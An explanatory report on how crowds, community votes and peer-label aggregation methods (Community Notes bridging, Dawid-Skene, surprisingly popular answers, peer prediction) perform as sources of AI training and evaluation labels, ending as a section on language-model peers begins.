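Suppose the correct answer is 100. One person answers 98 and gives their own answer a weight of 0.9, leaving 0.1 for the other person's. The other answers 60 and gives their own answer a weight of 0.4, leaving 0.6. After seeing each other's answers, they revise to 94.2 and 82.8, and their average rises from 79 to 88.5. If both had used a weight of 0.5, both would have moved to 79 and the average would have stayed the same.

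Across 59 group estimates, the groups whose accurate members stuck most firmly to their estimates also improved the most (a correlation of −0.71 with the change in error). This is less encouraging for judging technical answers than for counting sweets, where people may have some sense of how good their guess is. A persuasive wrong answer can make mistaken raters more confident than correct ones, and they would then keep their answers and pull the group in the wrong direction.

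Becker argues that the Zurich experiment was too small to detect a similar improvement. Researchers also disagree about how much network structure matters. Centola (2022), in *Network Science of Collective Intelligence*, names centralisation as the key network property governing the wisdom of crowds, but Almaatouq et al. (2020), in *When social influence promotes the wisdom of crowds*, reanalyse four datasets with 4,002 participants and argue that network structure is not enough to explain the results. A later paper, *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, makes the claim in its title. An earlier simulation study, *Effects of Social Influence on the Wisdom of Crowds* (2012), also concluded that influence can't be called good or bad in general, because its effect depends on how accurate and how varied the group is at the start.

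This seems the best reading of the dispute, and it fits the yes-or-no example, where the same display helped raters who started at 60% and harmed those who started at 40%. The lesson about centralisation also applies, because the first two raters to agree in a cascade have the same outsized influence as the person at the centre of a network. A comment that a website pins above the others could have a similar effect.

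One risk of yes-or-no labels is that a rater who switches from "correct" to "incorrect" after seeing the others' answers leaves no trace of their original opinion. A person who moves a numerical estimate from 60 to 75 still reveals some of it.

### Clinicians who compared risk estimates

Centola, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental evidence for structured information–sharing networks reducing medical errors*, tested the decentralised design on a technical task. In the study, 2,941 clinicians read descriptions of patients with problems such as chest pain and lower back pain. They estimated each patient's risk of harm from 0 to 100 and chose a treatment, such as sending the patient home or admitting them. They answered alone, then revised their answers twice. Before each revision, clinicians in networks saw the average risk estimate of four anonymous peers, but not those peers' treatment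 choices. The control group revised without any peer information.

The accuracy of the clinicians' risk estimates rose by 5.0 percentage points in the networks and 2.5 points in the control group. Half of the networks' improvement therefore came from looking at the case again. The share of correct treatment choices rose by 7.3 points in the networks and 4.3 points in the control group.

Most of the benefit went to the quarter of clinicians whose first risk estimates were worst. Their accuracy rose from 46% to 63% in the networks and from 47% to 56% in the control group. Accuracy here means closeness to the accepted risk, not the share of estimates that were correct. People chosen for an unusually bad first estimate tend to do better next time anyway, so the comparison with the control group matters. The most accurate quarter fell by about three points in both conditions, so seeing peers'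 estimates doesn't appear to have harmed them.

Men made up 74% of the control group but 63% of the networks, a bigger gap than random assignment would normally produce in samples this large. Still, both groups began with almost the same accuracy. *The reduction of race and gender bias in clinical treatment recommendations* reports an earlier experiment with similar networks. Clinicians initially made different recommendations for a Black woman and a white man with chest pain, and exchanging information in the networks reduced the difference.

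These results are more relevant to judging medical AI answers than results from counting sweets, but the participants were trained clinicians. They probably had useful knowledge to share even when their own first estimates were poor, while four lay raters may have none. The researchers also used the cases' accepted answers to pay participants for accuracy, and a developer often has no such answers.

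### Judge, reveal, revise

The experiments in Zurich, in the online networks and with clinicians all used the same basic order, which a rating project could adapt as follows:

1. The rater reads the AI answer and records an independent judgement, with an option to say "can't tell". They could also estimate the probability that the answer is correct.
2. The interface reveals peer information. It should come from the peers' own independent judgements, because revised ones may already reflect someone else's mistake.
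3. The rater keeps or changes the judgement.
4. The project stores both versions, along with what the rater saw in between.

Suppose the nine raters in the example, who are each right 60% of the time, first judge alone, then see all nine labels and adopt the majority view. Each rater's revised label is right 73% of the time, compared with an average of 65% when they judge in turn. The vote on the first labels is also right 73% of the time, so the group loses no accuracy. But this procedure can't make up for knowledge the raters lack. If each were right only 40% of the time, their revised labels would be right 27% of the time.

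A developer who pools several labels per answer should normally use the ones raters gave before seeing the others. These labels show how much raters disagreed before influencing one another, and methods that weight raters by reliability usually assume that their mistakes are independent. If a project will use only one person's label, the revised one may be better, provided that a trial on answers with trusted expert labels shows that revisions correct more mistakes than they introduce. Results from the decentralised networks suggest that averages of revised numerical estimates can sometimes be more accurate than averages of the first ones, but a project can check this only if it has kept both.

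Comparing each rater's judgements before and after seeing the others' may also help identify which raters to rely on. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* proposes improving a group's answer by using differences in how individuals respond to other people's estimates. In a rating project, someone who holds firm may know the subject or may just be stubborn, so this signal also needs checking against trusted labels.

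People who are asked for a judgement first can become attached to it. In Eickhoff's anchoring experiment, workers who guessed before seeing a document stuck too closely to their guesses. Raters should therefore read the answer and have time to check it before they give a judgement. The "can't tell" option may also help, because undecided people did most of the learning in the groups that faced tricky questions.

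Any trial of this procedure also needs a group that revises without seeing peers' judgments, so that the developer can measure the effect of a second look. One round of revision is a reasonable start, since the first exchange brought most of the benefit when people estimated proportions.

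## Do community votes track expert judgement?

Ordinary users have cast millions of votes on other people's answers on websites such as Reddit and Stack Exchange. Readers treat a high score as a sign that an answer is good, and AI developers turn the scores into training labels. Votes can come close to expert judgement when voters can check the content themselves, as they often can with news headlines. When they can't, a high score may only mean that people found the answer convincing, and a lucky early vote can raise the score further.

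### How upvotes become training labels

Training a reward model requires pairs of answers with one marked as better, and online discussions contain plenty of them. Stanford Human Preferences, a widely used collection that Ethayarajh and colleagues published in 2022, has 385,000 pairs of human-written comments from 18 Reddit forums, on topics from cooking to legal advice. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) gives the labelling rule: a comment counts as better if it was posted later than the other and still has a higher score. The score is upvotes minus downvotes, plus one.

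If one comment appears at 9 a.m. and scores 40, and another appears at noon and scores 55, the pair goes into the dataset because the later comment scored higher despite having less time to collect votes. If the scores were reversed, the rule would leave the pair out, because the earlier comment might owe its lead to its head start. But the rule doesn't correct for visibility. A site that puts high-scoring comments at the top of the page gives them more readers, and so more chances to collect votes.

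Some methods also use the size of the gap between two comments' scores. *VPO* (2024) uses the two scores to set how strongly the model should prefer one comment over the other, so anything that inflates a score affects training even when it doesn't change which comment scores higher.

Askell and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, used a different rule for Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites:

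score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the person who asked the question accepted the answer

An answer with more downvotes than upvotes scores −1. An answer with 15 upvotes scores 4, and so does an accepted answer with seven upvotes, so acceptance raises the score about as much as doubling the upvotes. But the person who accepts an answer is the one who asked the question and didn't know the answer. They may have tried it out, which is useful evidence that a software fix works but much weaker evidence that a legal or medical answer is right.

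This rule produced 5.8 million training pairs. Askell and colleagues made another 1.1 million by pairing Reddit conversations that differed only in the last comment and marking the one with more upvotes as better. Developers still use votes this way. *WorldPM* (2025) builds pairs from Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora, and *PrefPalette* (2025) took about 6.8 million pairs from one year of Reddit comments. In all these datasets, the label records which answer got more votes, and no specialist has to agree that it is correct.

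### What an early vote does

Readers can usually see a comment's score before they vote, so their votes aren't independent judgements. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) measured the effect in *Social influence bias*, using a news site that works much like Reddit. Over five months, they randomly gave some new comments an artificial first vote, up or down. The experiment covered 101,281 comments, according to MIT News' *How online ratings affect your judgment*. Because the assignment was random, a later difference in average scores had to come from the artificial vote, not from the comments' quality.

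An artificial upvote made further positive ratings 32% more likely and raised final ratings by 25% on average, according to the paper's abstract, as reprinted in The Living Library's *Social Influence Bias*. Artificial downvotes had no lasting effect because other users corrected them. The increase came partly from people changing their opinion and partly from more people voting, on a site where users already tended to upvote. It also varied by topic.

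Two equally good answers could therefore finish with scores of 40 and 50 because a friend of one author voted early. The timing rule in the Stanford data would not remove this pair if the higher-scoring answer was posted later. The rounding in Askell and colleagues' formula offers some protection, because a 25% increase adds about 0.32 to the base-2 logarithm of a large score, which would leave the rounded score unchanged about two-thirds of the time.

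If people vote on technical answers the same way, the effect would tend to increase false acceptance, because an undeserved upvote on a wrong answer would attract more upvotes, while readers would undo an unfair downvote on a correct one. However, the experiment used comments on news and measured popularity rather than accuracy, so we can't use it to estimate how many wrong answers end up ahead of correct ones.

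### What voters are able to check

Programmers can test an answer by running the code, which readers of medical advice can't do, but the test only shows whether the code works in the cases they try. Suppose a programmer asks on Stack Overflow, the Stack Exchange site for programmers, how to get rid of a security certificate error. One person suggests switching off the certificate check. The error disappears and the programmer accepts the answer, although the program will now connect to an impostor without warning. Another person explains how to install the right certificate, which takes longer. The first answer may well get more votes.

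Votes on code are therefore better evidence that the code runs than that it is secure. Raters in Wen and colleagues' study had a similar problem when incorrect programs passed the raters' own tests. A security specialist knows which further tests to run, but a voter who doesn't know about those tests can't tell that they are missing.

News headlines are easier to check, and lay crowds compare well with professionals at judging them. *Birdwatch* (2022), a paper by Twitter about the system now called Community Notes, reviews the evidence. In a study by Allen and colleagues (2021), small, politically balanced groups of crowdworkers rated the accuracy of headlines, and their ratings predicted whether most fact-checkers would call a headline true or false. Other results in the review are mixed. Well-informed crowdworkers did worse than professional fact-checkers in one comparison, even with help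 from algorithms, but a large enough panel of informed workers did better than three expert journalists in another.

Part of fact-checkers' advantage seems to come from lateral reading, which means leaving a web page to see what other sources report about it. They did this more than students and historians with PhDs, and judged online information better. Lay raters could learn to do the same, but it only helps when they can find and understand a reliable source. Web access did little to help the non-experts who tried the GPQA questions.

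Crowds in fact-checking experiments also differ from voters on a website, because researchers decide which headlines participants rate and can balance the group politically. On social media, people choose what to rate, and studies of Birdwatch suggest that its contributors tended to pick posts from the opposite political side.

### How Community Notes decides which notes to show

Community Notes is designed to correct for this kind of partisanship. Users of X, formerly Twitter, can write a short note that adds context to a misleading post, and other users rate whether the note is helpful. Meta's *Community Notes* describes a version of the system that Meta now uses in the United States in place of specialists at outside fact-checking organisations.

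An early version on Twitter recommended a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful". This rewarded notes that appealed to whichever side had more raters. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) recounts that contributors rated notes by their political allies as helpful, and that the company adopted a "bridging" algorithm in response. A note now needs support from people who usually disagree. The calculation has four main steps:

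1. Each rating becomes a number: 1 for "helpful", 0.5 for "somewhat helpful" and 0 for "not helpful".
2. Software finds the values that best reproduce all the ratings, using the formula below.
3. It leaves out raters with a poor record and repeats the calculation.
4. X shows a note if its own term in the formula, the note intercept, is at least 0.40.

The formula is:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

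Here μ is a general average for all ratings. The rater intercept iᵤ is higher for people who call most notes helpful. The viewpoint factors fᵤ and fₙ place the rater and the note on the same scale, so their product is positive when the two are on the same side and negative when they are on opposite sides. The note intercept iₙ is the helpfulness that the other terms don't explain. The software estimates the viewpoint factors from the pattern of who agrees with whom, without any data on anyone's politics.

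The software also penalizes large values, and it penalizes intercepts five times as heavily as viewpoint factors (0.15 against 0.03). It therefore attributes ratings to viewpoint wherever possible. The next table shows the results for three invented notes with ten ratings each, assuming that μ is 0.3, that no rater is unusually strict or lenient, and that each rater's viewpoint is either +1 or −1.

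| Ratings of the note | Passes the old 84% rule? | Note viewpoint | Note intercept | Shown now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five raters on each side, all "helpful" | Yes | 0 | 0.69 | Yes |
| Nine on one side "helpful", one on the other "not helpful" | Yes | 0.50 | 0.20 | No |
| Ten on one side, all "helpful" | Yes | 0.58 | 0.12 | No |

The third note has unanimous support but the lowest intercept. Only one side rated it, so the software can't distinguish whether people like the note because it is good or because it suits their side, and the second explanation incurs smaller penalties.

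The 0.40 threshold appears in both the Birdwatch paper and *Auditing the Auditors* (Alimohammadi, Huang and colleagues, 2026). X has also kept the basic formula but added other checks. According to its documentation (2025), a note must meet a higher threshold if unexpectedly many raters mark it "incorrect", counting those who would normally be unlikely to do so. Another update from X describes a delay of at least 30 minutes before a note appears, to allow more ratings. A second model can extend the delay to up to 180 minutes if it predicts that the note will lose its "helpful" status, but the formula always determines the final result.

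In the 2022 version, a rater's record included only ratings that were among the first five on a note and made within its first 48 hours. At that stage the note had no public status and the company had not released the other ratings, so raters couldn't improve their record by copying. At least 66% of a rater's early ratings had to match the notes' provisional results. Together with similar rules for people who wrote notes, this requirement removed about half of the raters.

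### Why bridging can't correct a shared mistake

Partisan raters make mistakes in opposite directions. A misleading note that pleases one side annoys the other, so the model can attribute the difference in ratings to viewpoint. If both sides lack the same knowledge, they make the same mistakes, and there is no disagreement to attribute to viewpoint. Suppose a note wrongly claims that Paxlovid and verapamil don't interact, and five raters on each side believe it. It gets the same ratings as the first note in the table, so it gets the same intercept of 0.69 and appears under the post. The note intercept includes everything that raters like regardless of their politics, including accuracy, clear writing and popular misconceptions.

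The model might in principle detect a division between specialists and everyone else, as it does with political groups. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) fitted two viewpoint scales to Community Notes data from June 2026, arranged so that the first captured the largest source of disagreement. Such a scale could represent expertise only if specialists rated many of the same notes as other people and consistently disagreed with them. Even then, bridging would select notes that both groups like. When a pharmacist and nine lay raters disagree about a drug, a developer would usually want to follow the pharmacist rather than find an answer that satisfies everyone.

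Twitter mainly judged the system by how readers reacted. In a 2022 announcement, Twitter reported that people found the notes about equally informative regardless of party, and that people who saw a note were 15% to 35% less likely to like or share the post. These results suggest that bridging reduced the partisan problem. They don't measure whether a specialist would have agreed with the notes, and a persuasive false note could do well on both measures.

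Rewarding raters for agreeing with the outcome may discourage independent judgement. In September 2022 the site introduced a score that rises when a contributor's ratings match a note's eventual status and falls when they don't. New contributors need a minimum score before they can write notes. Alimohammadi and colleagues compared ratings before and after 1 October 2022. The share of raters on the minority side fell from 41.6% to 36.2%, and some of those who remained moved closer to the centre. Among 1,202 people who were active in both periods, the correlation between their ratings and how well each note matched their viewpoint fell from 0.79 to 0.53. Controversial topics also attracted fewer notes than other topics after the change.

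Alimohammadi and colleagues interpret this as people hiding their real opinions to protect their scores. That is plausible, but the link between viewpoint and rating would also weaken if people had started judging notes on their merits, as the site wanted. Other changes could also have contributed, since Elon Musk bought Twitter in the same month and there was no group of raters exempt from the new score to compare with.

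The paper proposes judging raters by how predictable their ratings are once the formula accounts for their viewpoint and leniency. A rater could then always disagree with the majority without losing influence. This method predicted new ratings better than the existing one. But a rater who always falls for the same misconception is also predictable, and the test checked the method's predictions against other people's ratings, not expert labels.

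### Votes on AI models

Visitors to Arena, a public model-comparison site, type a request, see the work of two models without knowing which models they are, and vote for the better one. *Interaction-as-a-Judge* (2026) collected 6,858 of these votes comparing websites that AI models had built, including games, shopping pages and data tools. It removed ties and kept only votes from people who had used the websites for one to ten minutes. It then treated each visitor's choice as the correct label for testing AI judges.

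In a few minutes, visitors can discover that a game doesn't start, but they may not notice that a data tool calculates an average wrongly. Most would never find out that a shop stores passwords unsafely. An AI judge that matches these labels predicts visitors' preferences well, which is the dataset's purpose, but it may miss the same faults they do.

Visitors can disagree with experts on some pairs and still rank the models in the right order. Random mistakes shrink the better model's lead without reversing it, but mistakes that favour one model's style can put the wrong model first. Suppose experts compare 100 pairs of answers and prefer model A in 80 of them. The table shows two ways visitors might vote on the same pairs.

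| Visitors' mistakes | Pairs where visitors match experts | Votes for A | Votes for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely on every pair | 60 | 56 | 44 |
| Mostly in favour of B, which sounds more convincing | 62 | 46 | 54 |

Visitors agree with the experts slightly more often in the second case, yet they rank the models in the wrong order. So researchers can't tell whether a ranking is sound from the agreement rate alone. They also need to know which model benefits when visitors and experts disagree. The votes in the first case aren't good enough for training labels either, because 40 of the 100 pairs would have the wrong winner.

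Style is a likely cause of one-sided mistakes, since an assertive tone misled the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study. A ranking can allow for features that are easy to measure, such as length, by adding a term to the formula that links scores to choices:

P(visitor prefers A) = σ(quality of A − quality of B + γ × (length of A − length of B))

If γ is positive, visitors favour longer answers of equal quality, and the ranking can correct for this by using only the quality terms. But a longer answer may be better because it includes a necessary warning, and the correction could then remove some of the credit it deserves. The correction also doesn't help distinguish a true answer from a false one of the same length and tone.

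Counting only experts' votes would address the problem more directly, but a site would have to match voters to topics, because a cardiologist voting on a tax question is a lay voter. It would also get far fewer votes per comparison. In a more modest test, experts would judge a random sample of pairs that visitors had already voted on, without seeing the visitors' choices.

### Learning from what a community accepts

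Many communities have no usable set of paired votes. *Density-Guided Response Optimization* (Gerard and Volkova, 2026) tested whether a model could learn a community's preferences from the replies that its members normally write and accept. The method turns each reply into a list of numbers, so that replies with similar meanings are close together. For a new discussion, it finds the 150 most similar past discussions. It then picks the candidate reply that has more of the replies in those discussions close to it.

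The researchers first tried this on seven Reddit forums from the Stanford data, where they could compare its choices with the votes. Random guessing would match the votes half the time. The next table shows four of the results alongside those of a reward model trained on the votes.

| Forum | Method without votes | Reward model trained on votes |
|---|---|---|
| AskHistorians | 72% | 74% |
| AskHR (workplace questions) | 71% | 75% |
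| AskSocialScience | 64% | 80% |
| AskCulinary | 57% | 72% |

The method did better on pairs with a larger gap in votes. But the past replies it used in this test included both the winning and losing comments from each pair, so it measured how typical a reply was rather than whether people had approved of it. If most people in a forum repeat a misconception, a reply that repeats it will also look typical. Gerard and Volkova warn that the method reproduces a community's misinformation and harmful norms along with its style.

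They then used it to train a small language model on discussions from eating-disorder support groups and from Russian-language groups that document conflicts. AI judges preferred the results to those of ordinary training on the same text in 54% to 58% of comparisons. (For the Reddit support group, the paper's text gives 58.8%, but its table gives 53.8%.)

Three experts per community compared AI replies with real ones on 200 examples in total. They judged whether each reply was relevant and sounded like an authentic member of the group, but they did not check whether it was correct. Their agreement with one another was moderate (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.46), and the AI judges matched the expert majority 78% of the time. These results support using the AI judges to assess tone and relevance on a larger scale, but they don't show that the trained model gives sound advice to someone with an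 eating disorder. The paper also doesn't report how often the experts themselves preferred the new method to the alternatives.

One of the paper's examples involves semaglutide, a drug for diabetes and weight loss. A member of a support group wrote that people were buying it from compounding pharmacies, which mix their own versions of medicines, and that this was "not necessarily unsafe". Someone with medical training replied that nobody could guarantee the safety of these versions. To create a training pair, the method had to rank two artificial replies to the same message. One asked whether there was really a shortage of the drug, and the other explained that keto is a low-carbohydrate diet. The method ranked the reply about keto higher, but the ranking was essentially arbitrary because neither reply was close to anything the group normally accepted.

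## Can peer labels be trusted when there is no reference answer?

When nobody knows the right answers, a developer can judge raters only by comparing them with one another. This works well when raters make different mistakes, but if most of them make the same mistake, their labels look the same as if everyone were right. Some methods of combining peer labels can be more accurate than a simple vote, and one raised accuracy on general-knowledge claims from about 70% to 83%. But they all rely on assumptions that a developer can't check without some trusted labels.

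### Majority vote and the Dawid-Skene model

Majority vote gives a careful rater the same weight as someone who clicks at random. In 1979, Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates how reliable each rater is without knowing any of the right answers. When raters mark outputs as correct or wrong, the method gives each rater two error rates: how often they reject correct outputs and how often they accept wrong ones. It then works as follows:

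1. Take the majority vote as a provisional answer for every output.
2. Compare each rater's labels with the provisional answers to estimate that rater's error rates.
3. Recalculate the probability that each output is correct, giving more weight to raters who seem more reliable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates stop changing.

Suppose correct and wrong outputs are equally common. The method estimates that one rater is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time. The reliable rater marks an output "wrong" and the other two mark it "correct":

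odds that the output is correct = (0.6 / 0.4) × (0.6 / 0.4) × (0.1 / 0.9) = 0.25

Odds of 0.25 mean a probability of 20%, so the method selects one rater's label over the other two's. Multiplying the three terms is valid only if the raters' mistakes are unrelated.

If raters share mistakes, the method can treat the less accurate raters as more reliable. Suppose a pharmacist and four lay raters grade 100 AI answers. Everyone grades 70 of them correctly. The other 30 are wrong but persuasive, and all four lay raters accept them while the pharmacist rejects them. The provisional labels follow the lay majority, so they are wrong for those 30 answers. Measured against these labels, the lay raters appear to be 100% accurate and the pharmacist only 70%. Repeating the steps doesn't change the labels, so the final labels for those 30 answers are still wrong.

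### Pooling probabilities instead of votes

Results can be much better when raters know different things. In *Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments* (2025), Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues asked 376 people online to rate 1,200 general-knowledge claims, half of them true. Each person had 20 seconds to rate each claim from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The researchers then tried several ways of combining the ratings.

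| Method | Uses known answers? | Accuracy with many ratings per claim |
|---|---|---|
| One randomly chosen person | No | 62% |
| Majority vote | No | About 70% |
| Average probability | No | About 75% |
| Average log-odds | No | About 77% |
| Average log-odds, adjusted for each person's bias and overconfidence | Yes, for 600 other claims | About 82% |
| Joint model of people and claims | No | About 83% |

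Log-odds are the logarithm of p / (1 − p), where p is the probability a person gave. Averaging them gives extra weight to people who are nearly certain. The joint model extends Dawid and Skene's approach from yes-or-no answers to probabilities. It divides the probability scale into five bands and estimates how often each person uses each band for true claims and for false ones. It performed better than the original, so asking raters how sure they are is worth the small extra effort.

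If the participants' mistakes had been unrelated and the claims equally hard, a large group's majority vote would almost always have been right. The majority's actual accuracy stayed near 70%, so most participants must have been wrong about roughly three claims in ten. The joint model judged some of those claims correctly, probably because it could identify the better-informed participants from their answers on the claims that the majority got right. In the pharmacist example, by contrast, the lay raters' shared mistakes made them look like the reliable group.

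The experiment was also unusually favourable to the joint model. The model reached 83% with at least 50 ratings per claim, and every participant had rated hundreds of claims. A developer may have only a handful of labels per output, and if each rater has graded only one output, the model can't estimate individual error rates. The claims tested general knowledge, so we can't assume that a few well-informed people would stand out among lay raters of medical or legal answers.

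Pooled ratings may also be overconfident or underconfident. If two raters independently put the probability of a claim at 80%, and both are well calibrated, the combined odds are 4 × 4 = 16, or a probability of 94%. If both relied on the same article, the combined probability should stay at 80%. Real raters fall between these two cases. Stinson and colleagues found that treating the ratings as independent made the pooled probabilities overconfident, while averaging the log-odds made them underconfident. They corrected this with about 100 claims whose answers they knew. Without such a set, a developer may get better labels from pooling but won't know how much to trust them.

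### Confident mistakes about cropland

Large crowds can agree on wrong answers even when the task looks simple. In the online game Cropland Capture, 2,738 volunteers judged whether satellite images and photographs contained any cropland, answering "yes", "no" or "maybe". Salk, Sturn and colleagues (2016), in *Limitations of majority agreement in crowdsourced image interpretation*, had two remote-sensing specialists check 343 of the images.

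The volunteers' majority contradicted the specialists on 22% of the images. The error rate across the whole game was probably lower, because the researchers deliberately included many images that looked difficult. A shortage of votes can't explain the mistakes, since over 95% of these images had more than 30 ratings. The volunteers were confidently wrong on some images. Salk and colleagues doubt that methods like Dawid and Skene's could have corrected those cases, because such methods assume that the crowd is basically right.

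The volunteers disagreed more on images that also divided the specialists. On average, 49% of volunteers contradicted the specialists' final label on the harder images, compared with 23% on the easy ones. A developer could send the most disputed AI outputs to an expert, but would miss those that nearly all raters misjudge in the same way.

The scoring may have made some mistakes more common. When at least 80% of volunteers agreed, the game gave a point to those who matched the majority and took one from those who didn't. When agreement was lower, both "yes" and "no" earned a point. "Maybe" earned nothing, so a volunteer who guessed would score more on average than one who admitted doubt. The specialists judged about 85 of the images impossible to classify, but volunteers chose "maybe" for these only 10.5% of the time.

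Many volunteers answered "no" when an image showed only clouds or had failed to load. Salk and colleagues suspect that they took the question literally, since no cropland was visible. The researchers wanted to know about the land itself, so the right answer was "maybe". Once enough people had answered "no", the game rewarded others for doing the same. Raters of AI answers might learn a shared misreading of the guidelines if a project pays them for matching their peers. Salk and colleagues recommend preparing expert-checked items before a project opens and basing feedback on those items instead of on the majority's answers.

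### More raters, more misses

Raters can also make the same mistake as each other because the errors they need to catch are rare. People tend to miss more of what they are looking for when it seldom appears, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*. Participants looked at images of white blood cells and had to spot "blasts", which the instructions described as cancerous cells.

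The researchers first reanalysed a laboratory experiment with university students. When only 10% of the images showed blasts, the average student missed 51.1% of them. The researchers then took majority votes from groups of one, three, five and seven students. Larger groups missed more blasts, as we would expect when each rater is more likely to be wrong than right. When 25% of the images showed blasts, larger groups missed fewer.

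The field experiment took place on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small cash prizes by labelling medical images. The 290 participants saw unlabelled images, 20% of which showed blasts, mixed with images that had known answers, on which they received feedback. The researchers varied whether 20% or 50% of the feedback images showed blasts, and whether participants gave a yes-or-no answer or a probability.

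Participants who saw more blasts in the feedback images missed fewer in the unlabelled ones but raised more false alarms. When blasts made up 20% of both sets, individuals who gave yes-or-no answers missed 35% to 40% of them, and pooling nine answers reduced this to 28%. An image classifier trained on the pooled answers still missed 24%, so it learned most of the raters' bias.

Adding raters generally reduced misses in the field experiment. It did not reduce them when Epping and colleagues adjusted each person's probabilities to fit that person's record on feedback images in which blasts were rare. The pooled probabilities were then consistently too low and missed about 55% of blasts, however many people contributed. A second adjustment, applied to the pooled probabilities, cut misses to about 9%, with about 3% false alarms. Both adjustments needed images with known answers.

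The prevalence effect could become a bigger problem as AI systems improve. If only one answer in ten is wrong, raters may get used to approving answers and accept a larger share of the wrong ones. This is an inference, since spotting a blast is different from finding a false claim in fluent text. A developer could test it by mixing in extra answers known to be wrong, but someone would first have to identify them.

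### How Pl@ntNet weights its users

Rewarding agreement can disadvantage people with unusual knowledge. On the app Pl@ntNet, people identify plants from photographs and vote on one another's identifications. Lefort, Affouard and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperative learning of Pl@ntNet's Artificial Intelligence algorithm*, argue that weighting users by how often they agree with others would give botanists less influence than the average user, because many species are rarely seen. If a botanist recognises a rare orchid but five beginners name a common relative, an agreement score counts the botanist's label as a mistake.

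Pl@ntNet instead weights people by the number of different species they have identified correctly, judged by the community's current labels:

weight = n^0.5 − n^0.2 + 0.74

Here n is the number of species the user has identified. Those identified in the user's own observations count in full, and those identified only by voting on other people's observations count for a tenth. The app recalculates the labels and weights in turn, much like Dawid and Skene's method. But a disagreement doesn't directly lower a user's weight, because it only leaves n unchanged.

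A new user has a weight of 0.74, a user with eight species has 2.05, and a user with 100 species has 8.23. Pl@ntNet accepts a label if its supporters have a combined weight of at least 2 and at least 70% of all voters' weight. A user with eight species can therefore validate a label alone. A label from the user with 100 species would still be accepted if four new users agreed on a different one. With five to eleven new users against it, the label would still lead but wouldn't reach 70%, so Pl@ntNet would leave the observation out of its AI training data.

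Lefort and colleagues compared four methods on 26,811 observations that at least one of 98 botanists had labelled. The last column covers 1,263 observations on which users disagreed.

| Method | Labels matching the botanists | Botanists' species recovered, disputed observations |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 97% | 71% |
| Weights based on agreement with the majority | 98% | 73% |
| At least two votes and two-thirds agreement | 60% | 41% |
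| Pl@ntNet's weights | 99% | Almost 90% |

Agreement weights did slightly better than a simple majority, so the test doesn't show that these weights harmed the results by undervaluing botanists. Lefort and colleagues argue this but don't report the weights that botanists would have received. The comparison also favours Pl@ntNet's method. The pooled labels seem to include the botanists' own votes, since some observations had no other votes, so any method that gives botanists more weight will tend to match them more often.

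Dawid and Skene's method wasn't practical for Pl@ntNet. With 11,425 species, it would need a table for each user showing how often they confuse every species with every other, or about 100 trillion numbers for all 823,251 users. If raters only label AI outputs correct or wrong, the method needs just two error rates per rater. But any method that learns about individuals works poorly when people contribute little, and 310,564 of the Pl@ntNet users had voted only once.

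The researchers also tried counting Pl@ntNet's own AI model as an ordinary user. Its weight grew so much that it outweighed the human users. The next version of the model would then have learned mainly from the previous version's predictions. The researchers avoided this by giving the model a fixed weight, too small to validate a label alone. A developer who adds an AI system's votes to those of human raters would need a similar limit.

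### The "surprisingly popular" answer

Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed a rule in 2017 that can choose a minority's label without any record of how people did on other questions. Each rater gives a label and predicts how many others will choose each label. The rule picks the label that is more popular than the raters predicted.

Suppose 100 raters choose between the two answers to the drug question, where answer B is right.

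| Raters' own choice | Number of raters | Average prediction for A | Average prediction for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70 | 85% | 15% |
| B | 30 | 75% | 25% |
| Everyone | 100 | 82% | 18% |

Answer A got 70% of the votes, less than the predicted 82%. Answer B got 30%, more than the predicted 18%, so the rule picks B. People who know about the interaction expect most others not to know about it, while those who don't know have no reason to expect many people to disagree with them.

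The informed minority has to be larger than the raters predicted. If only five of the 100 raters chose B and everyone predicted that 10% would, B would be less popular than expected and the rule would pick A. The rule also depends on at least some raters knowing about the interaction.

A mistaken minority can also win. Suppose an AI answer correctly says that a vaccine doesn't cause autism. Eighty raters accept it and predict that 90% will do so. Twenty reject it but know that their view is unusual, so they predict that 80% will accept it. The average prediction is 88%, but only 80% accept the answer, so the rule rejects it. The rule works only when raters who know they are in the minority are also better informed, and a developer can't tell from the votes and predictions whether they are.

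### Rewarding labels that help predict other labels

Peer prediction also uses expectations about other people, but its purpose is to encourage honest reports. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser introduced it in 2005. Instead of paying a rater for agreeing with a peer, the method pays for a label that makes the peer's label easier to predict. One version uses this score:

score = log P(peer's label, given the rater's label) − log P(peer's label)

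Suppose raters mark 10% of AI answers "wrong". When one rater finds a mistake in an answer, there is a 30% chance that a peer will also mark it "wrong". If the project pays for agreement, the rater should hide the mistake, because "correct" will match the peer 70% of the time. Under peer prediction, the average score for an honest "wrong" is:

0.3 × log(0.3 / 0.1) + 0.7 × log(0.7 / 0.9) ≈ 0.15

The same calculation gives about −0.06 for dishonestly answering "correct". Reporting the mistake scores higher on average because "wrong" is a rare label, and matching on a rare label brings a large reward that makes up for the more frequent small losses.

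However, peers can also predict one another's labels for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Suppose raters check every answer, use each label half the time and agree with their peers 80% of the time. They score 0.19 per answer on average. Now suppose they stop checking and mark every confident-sounding answer "correct" and every hesitant one "wrong". If half the answers sound confident and everyone judges tone the same way, they always agree and score 0.69 per answer for much less work. Economists call it an uninformative equilibrium when raters settle on labels that give no information about quality. Marking everything "correct" would score zero under this method, because the peer's label would already be certain, but simpler versions of peer prediction can reward it.

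Peer prediction also can't correct an honest mistake. A lay rater can truthfully report what they believe and still be wrong.

### Language models as the peers

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, tested peer prediction with language models. All the peers were AI models, so the results are only indirect evidence about human raters.

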